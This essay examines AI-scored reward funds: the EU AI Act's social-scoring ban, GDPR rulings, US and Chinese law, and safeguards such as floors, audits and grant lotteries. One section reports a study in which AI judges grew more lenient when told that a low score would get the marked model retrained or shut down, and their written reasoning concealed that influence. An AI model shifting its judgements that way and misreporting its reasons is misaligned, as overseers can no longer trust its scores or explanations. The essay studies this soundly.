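| Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors in Vienna wash their hands in 1847 | The hospital did not renew his post | Hand-washing became standard in hospitals |
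| Martin Luther King | 63% of Americans viewed him unfavourably in 1966 | 94% viewed him favourably in 2011 |
| Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and CFC refrigerants | American chemists gave him their highest award in 1941 | Governments banned leaded petrol and phased out CFCs |

A criterion based on votes would have ruled out King in 1966, and one based on the judgement of respected colleagues would have ruled out Lay and Semmelweis. Measured results would have favoured Semmelweis, because deaths among new mothers on his ward fell from about 18 per cent to 2 per cent within a few months. But they would also have favoured Midgley, whose products worked very well. Scientists did not warn that CFCs could damage the ozone layer until 1974, thirty-three years after his award. Even a retroactive fund that waited years before paying would have paid him long before then.

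This test is hard to run on an AI judge because a modern language model's training data includes how these stories ended. A fund could remove the names and dates, but the model might still recognise the cases. Some researchers have begun training models only on text written before a certain year, and these would give a fairer test. One could ask such a model to score Lay's conduct using only what people had written by 1738.

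The test is also biased, because the table leaves out the many people whom their contemporaries condemned and later generations still condemn. For every Semmelweis there were many doctors with useless cures, and a fund that favoured unpopular ideas would mostly pay for bad ones. We cannot expect any fixed criterion to recognise someone like Lay in advance, but a fund can check whether such a person could carry on without its approval. Lay lived in a cave, grew his own food and made his own clothes, so when the Quakers expelled him, they could not starve him into silence.

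## What does the law allow?

Few laws deal directly with rewards for contributing to society. The closest are bans on social scoring, which European lawmakers and some American states adopted mainly because they feared that institutions would punish people for low scores. These bans also limit rewards, because giving more to some people means giving less to others.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI according to risk and forbids a few uses. Article 5(1)(c) bans certain kinds of social scoring and has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, although these can do the most damage with a score.

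Two days after the ban began to apply, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. An organisation breaks the ban only if it meets three conditions:

- It sells or uses an AI system.
- The system scores people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics.
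- The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment that is either out of context or disproportionate.

The ban applies only to systems that use AI, and the Act doesn't count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. Australia's welfare software follows fixed rules, so the ban probably wouldn't cover a copy of it in Europe, however harshly it treated people. The ban could apply if the agency running the copy added a language model to judge jobseekers' excuses.

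Under the scoring condition, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and social behaviour includes paying debts, obeying traffic rules and volunteering. The evaluation must use data from a period of time, so a reputation built up over years counts, but marking one grant application probably doesn't. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider all the circumstances, so an organisation probably couldn't avoid the condition by splitting a long record into many one-off scores.

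Treatment counts as worse if a person does less well than others because of the score, for example when an agency picks them out for a fraud inspection, even if this causes no harm. The ban can still apply when a human makes the final decision, as long as the AI's output played a large enough part. It also makes no difference whether the organisation produced the score itself or got it from someone else.

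Treatment is out of context when an organisation uses data from one part of life to decide something unrelated. The Commission gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates a claimant's fraud risk from their social media behaviour or their spouse's nationality. The guidelines illustrate disproportionate treatment with a town that withdraws benefits from residents with low trust scores, partly because they volunteer too little or return library books late.

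### When a reward counts as worse treatment

The European Commission accepts that AI scoring can help "steer good behaviour". But it says the ban may cover awards and preferential treatment, such as priority for housing, because favouring some people means treating others less well.

Read literally, this would make almost every reward count as worse treatment of the people who don't get it. Suppose a city charges households €200 a year for waste collection and gives recyclers €20 off. Charging everyone €180 and adding €20 for those who don't recycle would have the same result, so it would make little sense to allow the discount and forbid the surcharge. Whether the scheme is legal therefore depends on its context and whether it is proportionate.

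In one lawful example from the guidelines, an online shop uses AI to identify customers who buy often and return little, and offers them faster returns or refunds without having to send the goods back. The Commission considers this justified, partly because other customers can still use the standard returns process, which works much like an unconditional floor. This suggests that a reward is much safer legally when it adds to a service that everyone keeps than when it decides who gets the service. Penalties can also be lawful. For example, a car insurer may charge a customer more because a device in the car shows that they speed, as long as the increase matches the risk.

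### From grants to citizen scores

The table applies the ban to several reward systems, assuming that each uses AI and follows people or projects over time.

| System | Scores people? | Same context? | Proportionate? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for organisations | Usually not | Yes | Usually | Allowed |
| Money off the waste charge for recycling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Cheaper bus tickets for recycling | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear |
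| Housing priority for volunteers | Yes | No | Doubtful | Probably banned, unless national law justifies it |
| General citizen score | Yes | No | No | Banned |

The ban does not in principle cover a fund that scores organisations, even if the score indirectly affects people, such as residents whose town gets a smaller budget. It can apply if the score adds up evaluations of an organisation's members and directly affects them. A fund could safely rate a charity on its results, but the ban might apply if the fund rated every volunteer's behaviour, averaged the ratings and divided the grant among the volunteers. Software is harder to classify because many projects have only one maintainer. Scoring the code is probably not the same as scoring the maintainer, and a fund that pays for software because it is useful is in any case using the data in their original context.

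The rule about context can have odd results. If a city gives people who recycle a discount on bus fares, a resident who doesn't recycle pays more than a neighbour who does, because of data about their bins. On a strict reading, that is unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, and nobody has to show that it is also disproportionate. The city could argue that the contexts are related because recycling and public transport both concern the environment. The guidelines don't include a case like this. A cautious city can apply the discount to the waste charge instead, or count bags without using AI.

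Giving volunteers priority for housing is riskier because homes are scarce and people need them. Suppose a city has ten flats and ranks applicants by need. If five volunteers ranked below tenth move to the front, the people ranked sixth to tenth miss out, and some of them may be too ill to volunteer. The city's best defence is that the ban doesn't affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose under national law, so a housing statute that rewarded volunteering might protect the city. But the statute would also have to comply with EU law, including the rules against discrimination.

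English councils have run similar schemes without AI. Ealing, in London, reserved 20 per cent of its lettings for working households and well-behaved tenants. Claimants argued that this discriminated against women, disabled people and older people, and the High Court agreed in 2016. The Court of Appeal overturned much of that ruling in 2017.

The Commission's clearest example of a banned system is one in which a government rates citizens on their social life, online activity, shopping and bills, and makes it harder for people with low scores to travel, borrow or find work. Making such a system voluntary might not make it legal, because the ban doesn't depend on consent. People who refused to join could still pay more than people with high scores.

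### Rules for benefits outside the ban

The AI Act may class a system as high-risk even if it doesn't ban it. High-risk uses include helping public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits and healthcare, or whether to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee the results. A public agency must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using the system, and must tell people that it is using AI to make decisions about them.

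The list also covers AI that evaluates workers' performance, so a community that pays members according to an AI score might have to follow these rules if the authorities treated the members as workers. The list doesn't include research grants, so a foundation that screens proposals with AI probably doesn't have to follow the rules.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for these uses until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

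An agency that launches an AI system for benefits in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to comply, while one that launches in January 2028 would have to comply at once. This gives agencies a reason to launch early and put off improvements. The ban on social scoring has no such grace period, and the amendment left it unchanged.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers software whether or not it counts as AI. Article 22 generally bars organisations from using automation alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions when a law authorises the decision, a contract requires it or the person has explicitly agreed to it, but safeguards are still required.

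SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA withheld the details and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without this rule, only the lender would have a duty to explain the score, even though it didn't understand how SCHUFA had reached it.

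The judgment matters for any fund that buys scores from an AI company and has its staff sign them off. The Court set no percentage threshold, but staff who approve 990 of every 1,000 recommendations are probably drawing strongly on the score. The company that supplies the AI judge may then be responsible for the decision. Small perks, such as a €20 discount, probably fall outside Article 22 because they are unlikely to have a serious effect on anyone.

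The Court went further in a 2025 case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which began when a customer was denied a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that people have a right to a clear account of the procedures and principles behind such a decision, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. One acceptable way to give that account is to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. So a European fund can probably keep its exact weights secret to discourage gaming, but it must be able to tell a rejected person what counted against them.

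The GDPR also generally bars organisations from using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. A city that turned waste records into a score for cultural discounts could break this rule even if it didn't use AI.

### Bologna and Fidenza

On 8 June 2022 the Italian data protection authority opened three inquiries into local reward schemes, warning of "citizenship by points". It relied on data protection law because the AI Act was still a proposal.

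Bologna was planning a voluntary "Smart Citizen Wallet". Residents would earn points for sorting their waste, using public transport, managing energy well, using the city's culture card and avoiding municipal fines. They could spend the points on discounts from the bus and utility companies or on cultural activities. A member of the city's government compared it to collecting points at a supermarket, according to a press report reposted on an Italian technology policy mailing list (Nexa, *Bologna*).

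Fidenza, a smaller town in the same region, introduced a points card for public-housing tenants. Tenants would lose 10 points for a barbecue on the balcony, and 25 points plus a €50 fine for letting someone from outside the household stay without permission, according to L'Indipendente's *Il comune di Fidenza introduce la patente a punti* (2022). They would also lose 10 points for drinking alcohol or feeding pigeons in the shared areas. Inspectors could enter homes to check. LabParlamento, an Italian politics website, reported that tenants could earn benefits but could also lose their tenancy.

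A third scheme, the Pollicino project, asked people aged 16 and over to let an app record their journeys in return for prizes from private companies. Citino (2022), in *Cittadinanza "a punti" e social scoring*, argues that consent alone doesn't make this lawful. Consent is a doubtful legal basis under the GDPR when a public authority asks for it, because people may feel unable to refuse.

Vigorito, in *Sul crinale tra data altruism e social scoring*, compares the project with "data altruism", an EU legal category for people who share data for the public good. The definition excludes any payment beyond the costs of sharing, so prizes would probably disqualify the project. It isn't clear how any of the three inquiries ended, as Vigorito described them as recent at the time of writing.

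The AI Act might now treat Bologna's mild scheme more strictly than Fidenza's harsh one. Bologna's wallet would have combined behaviour from several parts of life and rewarded it in others, which is the pattern that the rule about context forbids. Fidenza used conduct in public housing to make decisions about public housing, so a tenant would have to argue that losing a home over barbecues and guests was disproportionate. If inspectors deduct points by hand using a fixed list, the ban doesn't apply because no AI is involved.

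### Has anyone enforced the ban?

Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found in early 2026 that none had announced a case about social scoring. None seems to have announced one since.

This is weak evidence that everyone complies. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and countries had to name theirs by August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. If an authority investigates, the organisation has to show that its data are relevant and its treatment of people proportionate, so an honest fund would benefit from keeping records of both.

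Older laws have already stopped similar systems, including SyRI in the Netherlands. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, but abandoned it after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

### The United States

The United States has no federal ban on social scoring, but Texas has a state ban, in an AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Its wording closely follows the European ban on AI scores that lead to out-of-context or disproportionate treatment, and it also covers scores that infringe a person's constitutional or legal rights. But it applies only to government bodies, and it exempts public universities and hospital districts. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, after giving the offender 60 days to fix the problem. A private company in Texas could still run a general citizen score, as long as it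 broke no other law.

Florida took the opposite approach in 2023 with a law that bars banks from refusing customers because of a "social credit score" based on factors such as political opinions or religion.

The constitutional right to due process probably protects more people than these bans do. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. Courts now weigh how much the person could lose, how likely the procedure is to lead to a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government. Weighing these factors is close to asking how sure an agency should be before it stops someone's benefits.

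In the United States, due process covers only things to which a person has a legal claim. Someone on Medicaid who meets the conditions has such a claim, but a volunteer who hopes for a discretionary bonus usually doesn't. The law therefore allows allocators to take much less care with bonuses than with benefits.

One American case involved a score similar to a contribution score. Houston's school district used a private company's algorithm to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its method secret. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge didn't decide whether the scores were accurate, because the claim didn't depend on it. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores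 they couldn't verify.

### China

China had no general law on social credit at the end of 2025, although the government had published a draft in 2022. Instead, national lists set out what authorities may record as credit information and which penalties they may impose. In March 2025, the Communist Party and the government issued guidelines that kept this approach and called for easier ways to repair a bad record.

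Under these rules, Chinese authorities need permission to impose a penalty, but they don't have to show that it relates to what the person did. For example, a court can stop someone who ignores a judgment debt from buying plane tickets because the rules allow it. Under the European ban, if AI had produced the decision, the court would also have to justify the connection between the debt and the travel restriction, perhaps by arguing that people who can afford to fly can afford to repay.

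China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 comes closer to the GDPR. People can demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, and can refuse the decision if it was made by automated means alone. They may find it hard to use these rights against the state, since the officials who enforce the law answer to the same government.

Chinese rules also leave officials much freer to reward people than to punish them, so it matters a lot whether officials call something a reward or a punishment. In Youxiqiao, the village where points affect each household's share of collective profits, leaders can describe a large share as a reward. But a household with few points gets less money than its neighbours, and under the Commission's definition that alone would be unfavourable treatment.

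## Which safeguards address which risk?

The law bans some reward systems but leaves most of the design to their operators. Operators can guard against exclusion, gaming, capture and value lock-in, but every safeguard has a drawback, and many make one of the other risks worse.

### Protecting people with low scores

An unconditional floor stops a low score from leaving someone with nothing. DeepMind's mixed rule provided one by sharing out half the field equally. The usual objection is that people who get something for nothing will contribute less. Eva Vivalt and colleagues tested this in a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The results, released in 2024, showed that the first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the second, a small drop for such a large payment.

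A floor makes Sybil attacks more profitable, because a fake account needs no score to collect it. If 100 members share 30 units equally, each gets 0.3. A member who registers ten extra accounts holds 11 of 110 shares and gets 3 units. The fund therefore has to check that members are real. People without papers or a fixed address may find that hardest to prove, and they are the people the floor should help most.

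Short penalties let people earn back a lost reward. The allocator that Koster and colleagues trained excluded players often but briefly, whereas Arkansas shut people out of Medicaid for the rest of the calendar year. A short exclusion deters cheating less, but a fund can compensate by checking more often. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the punishment.

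Continuing payment during an appeal protects people while a possible mistake is investigated. American states generally have to keep covering a Medicaid patient who asks for a hearing before the cut-off date, though they may reclaim the cost if the patient loses. In the example of a million monthly checks, if everyone who failed the software's check appealed, the agency would keep paying about five rule-breakers for every person it had wronged. Continuing payment is worth it if a wrongful cut-off does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Slow hearings raise the cost and give cheats a reason to appeal.

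Most people never appeal a rejection. KFF found that patients in Medicare Advantage, the private health plans for older Americans, appealed about 12 per cent of refusals to approve treatment in 2023 and won, fully or partly, more than 80 per cent of those appeals. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, but some of the others must have had good cases too. A fund could find such cases by rechecking a random sample of the rejections nobody contested.

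Someone also needs the authority to overturn a score. Applicants to CRANE got a second look only after public protests. The call's budget was up to £580,000, with awards of up to £50,000 (CRANE, 2026), so paying a named person to reread rejections would probably have cost little by comparison. But a person with this power can favour friends, which is a form of capture, and many will simply agree with the software. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. Publishing how often each reviewer overturns a score would expose both problems.

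### Audits

A random deep audit checks what somebody did instead of what they wrote about it. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, worked out how many audits it takes to make lying pointless. Suppose a fund has k prizes worth 1 each and can audit B of the winners at random. Anyone it catches lying loses the prize and pays a fine of c. Lying then isn't worth it if

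(1 + c) × B/k ≥ 1

With 20 prizes and no fine, the fund has to audit all 20 winners. If the fine equals the prize, it has to audit 10, and if the fine is three times the prize, it has to audit 5.

Estornell and colleagues proved that when everyone above a threshold gets paid, the fund should audit, with equal probability, everyone who could have gained by lying, rather than concentrate on the claims that look most suspicious. If it checked claims of volunteering more often than claims of mentoring, cheats would claim to be mentors. The exceptions are claims that can't be false, which need no audit, and claims that can't be true, which always need one.

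The model in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) implies that if a fund can't afford enough audits, the people it catches lying will be those with the least to claim honestly. Suppose the highest claim pays 100, and anyone caught making it falsely has to return the money and pay another 100. If the fund audits one in five of these claims, a false one is worth 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 60 on average. People whose honest claim would pay more than 60 tell the truth, and everyone else lies. The penalties therefore fall on people with smaller honest claims, so audits can add to exclusion.

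In the model, larger penalties always help the fund, but in practice many people can't pay a fine, and a guaranteed floor limits what the fund can take from them. Das and colleagues present audits, in which AI chooses whom to check and a person does the checking, as an alternative to letting AI cut people off. UKRI plans lighter, in-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards. Interviews would catch applicants who don't understand their own AI-written proposals, but a confident speaker could still exaggerate.

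### Waiting for results and adding judges

Delaying payment leaves time to discover false claims. It also hurts contributors without savings, as Optimism's builders found, so a fund could pay half immediately and half after two years.

Waiting for results does little good unless someone independent checks them. From 2012 the British government paid English councils up to £4,000 for each "troubled family" they turned around. The councils reported success with about 99 per cent of the families. An independent evaluation in 2016 found no consistent evidence that the programme had made a difference, partly because many families would have improved anyway.

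Using several judges can cancel out their individual quirks. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well AI agents clean up after computer break-ins, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google marked the same work. The OpenAI model was the strictest, and none noticeably favoured its own company's agents. In a sample of 60 marking points, the models' scores were within one point of a human expert's 98 per cent of the time. These judges had a detailed marking scheme, which a fund judging contributions to society would struggle to write. Adding more judges also soon stops helping. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a study of 280 grant applications in which averaging the scores of more than four reviewers hardly improved predictions of the board's decision.

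Adding judges doesn't remove a bias that they share. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told three different AI judges that the model they were marking would be retrained or shut down if it scored low. All three became more lenient, and in the worst case a judge's detection of unsafe content fell by 30 per cent. A fund could reduce this bias by not telling its AI judges what depends on the score.

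### Lotteries above a quality line

People also gain less from gaming a score if small differences in it don't matter. In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and the winners are drawn at random from those. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued early on for this approach because panels can't reliably rank good proposals. Wang cites an Australian analysis in which 59 per cent of 620 funded grants would sometimes have lost with different reviewers, and only 9 per cent of all 2,705 applications would always have won. Small differences in score mean even less when an AI judge bunches its marks together, as Google's Gemma did.

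*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) argues that a lottery should also reduce wasted effort, because applicants only have to meet a minimum standard and don't need to keep polishing their proposals to beat one another. But a lottery also weakens the incentive to contribute more, since someone who barely meets the standard has the same chance as someone who contributed ten times as much.

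More than ten funders have tried awarding grants partly by lottery, according to Feng's (2026) summary of a *Nature* article for the Chinese news site ScienceNet. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began using a lottery for its small research grants in 2022. It extended the trial after the diversity of applicants and award holders increased (British Academy, 2025).

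| | Before the lottery | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per round | About 600 | Over 1,100 in the latest |
| Asian or Asian British share of applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British share of awards | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British share of applications | 3% | 4% |
| Black or Black British share of awards | 2% | 3% |
| Awards outside Oxford, Cambridge and London | 85% | 87% |

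Awards changed about as much as applications did, so the lottery seems to have worked mainly by changing who applied. An Academy official told *Nature* that many scholars had not applied before because they assumed that top universities would take all the money. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), one of whom works for the Academy, compared the scheme with two Academy fellowships and estimated that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year.

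The extra applications lower each applicant's chance of an award. SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias* reports that about 27 per cent of some 900 applications a round succeeded, or roughly 240 awards. The same number of awards would give each of 600 applicants a 40 per cent chance, and each of 1,100 a 22 per cent chance. The Academy's assessors no longer have to rank proposals, but more scholars now spend time on ones that fail. Rejected applicants may at least take rejection better, according to the Academy's head in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

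Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) uses a lottery only for its second-best group of proposals. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) found a gap of about 2 percentage points between male and female applicants' success rates, and about 9 between those of white applicants and others. A more typical draw would have left gaps of about 4 and 12, so part of the improvement was luck. Even a draw among every fundable proposal would have made little difference, because a lottery can't undo bias in deciding which proposals are fundable.

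A German foundation that supports university teaching holds a lottery before peer review. In 2024 it received 6,033 short outlines, drew 500 and reviewed full proposals only from those. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this cost €4.2 million in people's time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who wanted to had written a full proposal. Women's share of awards rose from 38 per cent to about 47 per cent, but the earlier round had taken applicants first come, first served, so this doesn't show that the lottery is better than ordinary review. Applicants split almost evenly over which system they preferred, and only 35 per cent thought the lottery fairer. Anyone can now produce a 1,500-character outline with AI in minutes, so a draw this early encourages people to enter several times by posing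 as different applicants.

Lotteries also create a fair test of whether the money does any good. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers in New Zealand for nearly four years after a draw. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but with so few people the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.39. Optimism could have learned more about its programme from a lottery than from five rounds of votes.

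*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a lottery with equal odds can fund a weak proposal over a clearly stronger one. The Swiss National Science Foundation avoids this by drawing lots only among proposals that it can't confidently rank above or below the funding line. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) found in real review data that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points, because it moved them across a cutoff.

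Their solution is to let the chance rise steadily with the score:

chance = w × score + b, but never below 0 or above 1

The value w sets how steeply the chance rises with the score, and the fund sets b so that the chances add up to the number of awards. Suppose four applicants score 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, there are two awards, and w is 2. Then b is −0.6 and the chances are 0, 20, 80 and 100 per cent. If the second applicant's score rises to 0.5, b becomes −0.7 and that applicant's chance rises only to 30 per cent. Applicants still gain something by doing better, but also by polishing their applications.

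### Keeping the criterion out of interested hands

A jury drawn by lot is hard to capture because nobody can lobby its members before the draw. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members chosen to match the population, recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The weak point is the draw itself. The polling company that selected the assembly's members discovered that one of its recruiters had found seven replacements through personal contacts.

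People who accept an invitation to serve on a jury may also differ from those who decline. Britain's climate assembly wrote to 30,000 homes, and about 6 per cent replied. Jurors start out knowing little about the work they judge, so whoever briefs them gains influence. In Optimism's fifth round, most people surveyed preferred the experts' choices to the non-experts'. A jury is therefore probably better at choosing the criterion than at scoring projects.

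In a small field, almost every expert hopes for a grant, so it is hard to separate the people who write the criterion from the people it pays. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study of experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration suggests a narrower rule. Advisers with financial ties only to the company under review tended to vote for its drug, while those with ties to several competing companies did not. A software fund could let maintainers from rival projects help write its criterion, alongside teachers and users.

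Public records of every change make it harder to rewrite a criterion to suit a friend. Evidence for this comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American heart-disease trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main measure of success in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes may explain part of the drop. A published record also helps people game the score, unless the fund holds back the exact weights until a round is over.

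### Keeping the criterion and the winners open to change

An expiry date requires a criterion's supporters to justify keeping it, instead of leaving critics to argue against it. The British Academy's lottery was due to end in 2025, and the Academy extended it to 2028 after looking at the results. If the fund reverts to equal shares when people can't agree on a renewal, those who gain from the criterion have to win over the others. If the old criterion continues instead, the expiry date has little effect. Each renewal also gives interested parties another chance to lobby, and frequent changes unsettle contributors, so a term of three to five years is probably better than one year.

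Reserving a share of rewards for work that the criterion rates low protects against errors in the criterion. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a researcher who wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers. Because the language is poorly studied, the researcher has no dataset or partners and loses to a proposal about English, so the language stays poorly studied. Trattner and LaRosa propose separate support for good questions that can't yet produce a competitive application.

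Another method is the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the others would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used it since 2017. Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers rejected by an AI conference, ranking them by how far one reviewer's score stood above the next highest. The top papers in this ranking later did about as well as papers drawn at random, while those with the best average scores did about 8 percentile points better in citations. But citations come from the same research community that supplied the reviewers, so the test can't show whether golden tickets would rescue good work that the community wrongly rejects, as it did Semmelweis's. Wang also inferred each reviewer's enthusiasm from the scores, whereas a real reviewer with only one ticket would choose more carefully.

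Capping the total amount each recipient can receive keeps early winners from getting too far ahead. The US National Institutes of Health proposed a cap in May 2017, equivalent to about three standard grants per researcher, partly because extra grants to the same laboratory seemed to bring diminishing returns. It dropped the plan within weeks after protests from scientists, many of whom would have lost money. Caps also give teams a reason to split into several recipients. Limits on applications are easier to introduce, and UKRI uses them, but Salmon (2026) notes in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that universities then do the first round of selection, often with less experience.

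Having several funds with different criteria lets a person rejected by one apply to another, provided the funds don't all use the same AI model. Several funds cost more to run than one, and applicants have to apply more often.

### Whether an AI may decide at all

None of these safeguards determines which decisions an AI should make. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws its tests for this from administrative law, which has long dealt with expert agencies that know more than the legislatures overseeing them. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, including how companies share computing power among users, but the tests also suit a contribution fund.

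1. Does the AI have a clear principle to follow? "Reward contribution to society" gives it almost none, while "pay for maintaining software that hospitals use" rules out most mistakes.
2. Is the question a major one? American courts expect Congress to say so explicitly before an agency decides something of great importance. A fund's members should likewise decide for themselves whether teaching counts.
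3. Can the AI give its real reasons? Courts reject justifications that an agency invents afterwards.
4. Could the people affected comment, and did the AI have to answer them?
5. Does an accountable person approve large changes?

The third test is the hardest for current models to pass. Caputo hopes that reading a model's written reasoning could reveal more about its motives than anyone can learn about an official's. But when the judges studied by Gupta and colleagues became more lenient, their written reasoning never mentioned the consequences that had influenced them. Until written reasoning becomes a more reliable guide to motives, an AI can safely approve routine payments and suggest scores, but a person should make any decision that takes away something people need.

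### Combining the safeguards

The table shows which risks the main safeguards reduce and which they can increase.

| Safeguard | Exclusion | Gaming | Capture | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional floor | Reduces | Increases | | Reduces |
| Appeals with continued payment | Reduces | Increases | Increases | |
| Random audits | Increases | Reduces | | |
| Delayed payment | Increases | Reduces | | |
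| Lottery above a line | Reduces | Both | Reduces | Reduces |
| Jury drawn by lot | | | Reduces | Reduces |
| Public record of changes | | Increases | Reduces | |
| Expiry dates | | | Increases | Reduces |
| Reserved share | Reduces | | Increases | Reduces |
| Cap on totals | | Increases | | Reduces |

Suppose a community of 100 members has 100 units to give out each year as a bonus on top of their other income.

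| Part | Units | How the fund divides it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 30 | 0.3 to every member |
| Scored reward | 40 | In proportion to score, up to 2 per member |
| Lottery | 20 | 20 prizes of 1, drawn among the 60 members above a quality line |
| Reserve | 10 | Chosen by a jury drawn by lot, from work the criterion rates low |

The scored reward is the largest part because the fund exists to encourage contributions, so a member should gain more from contributing than from belonging. The floor is second largest, so that a member who scores zero still has something to build on. The lottery gets 20 units because many scores will be too close to separate fairly. The reserve gets only 10 units a year because most work that a reasonable criterion rates low isn't very useful, but that is enough to find out whether the criterion is missing something.

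A member with a tenth of all the points would get 10 units if scores alone determined rewards. Under this design, that member gets 2.3, or 3.3 with a lottery prize, and any money above the cap goes to the other scorers. If the fine for lying equals a lottery prize, auditing ten of the 20 winners is enough to remove the expected gain from lying. The fund can take the fine out of later rewards without reducing the floor.

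These proportions are a judgement, and they depend most on how much members need the money. If members lived on it, the floor would have to cover food and rent before any money went to them according to their scores. A prize fund for software companies might need no floor.
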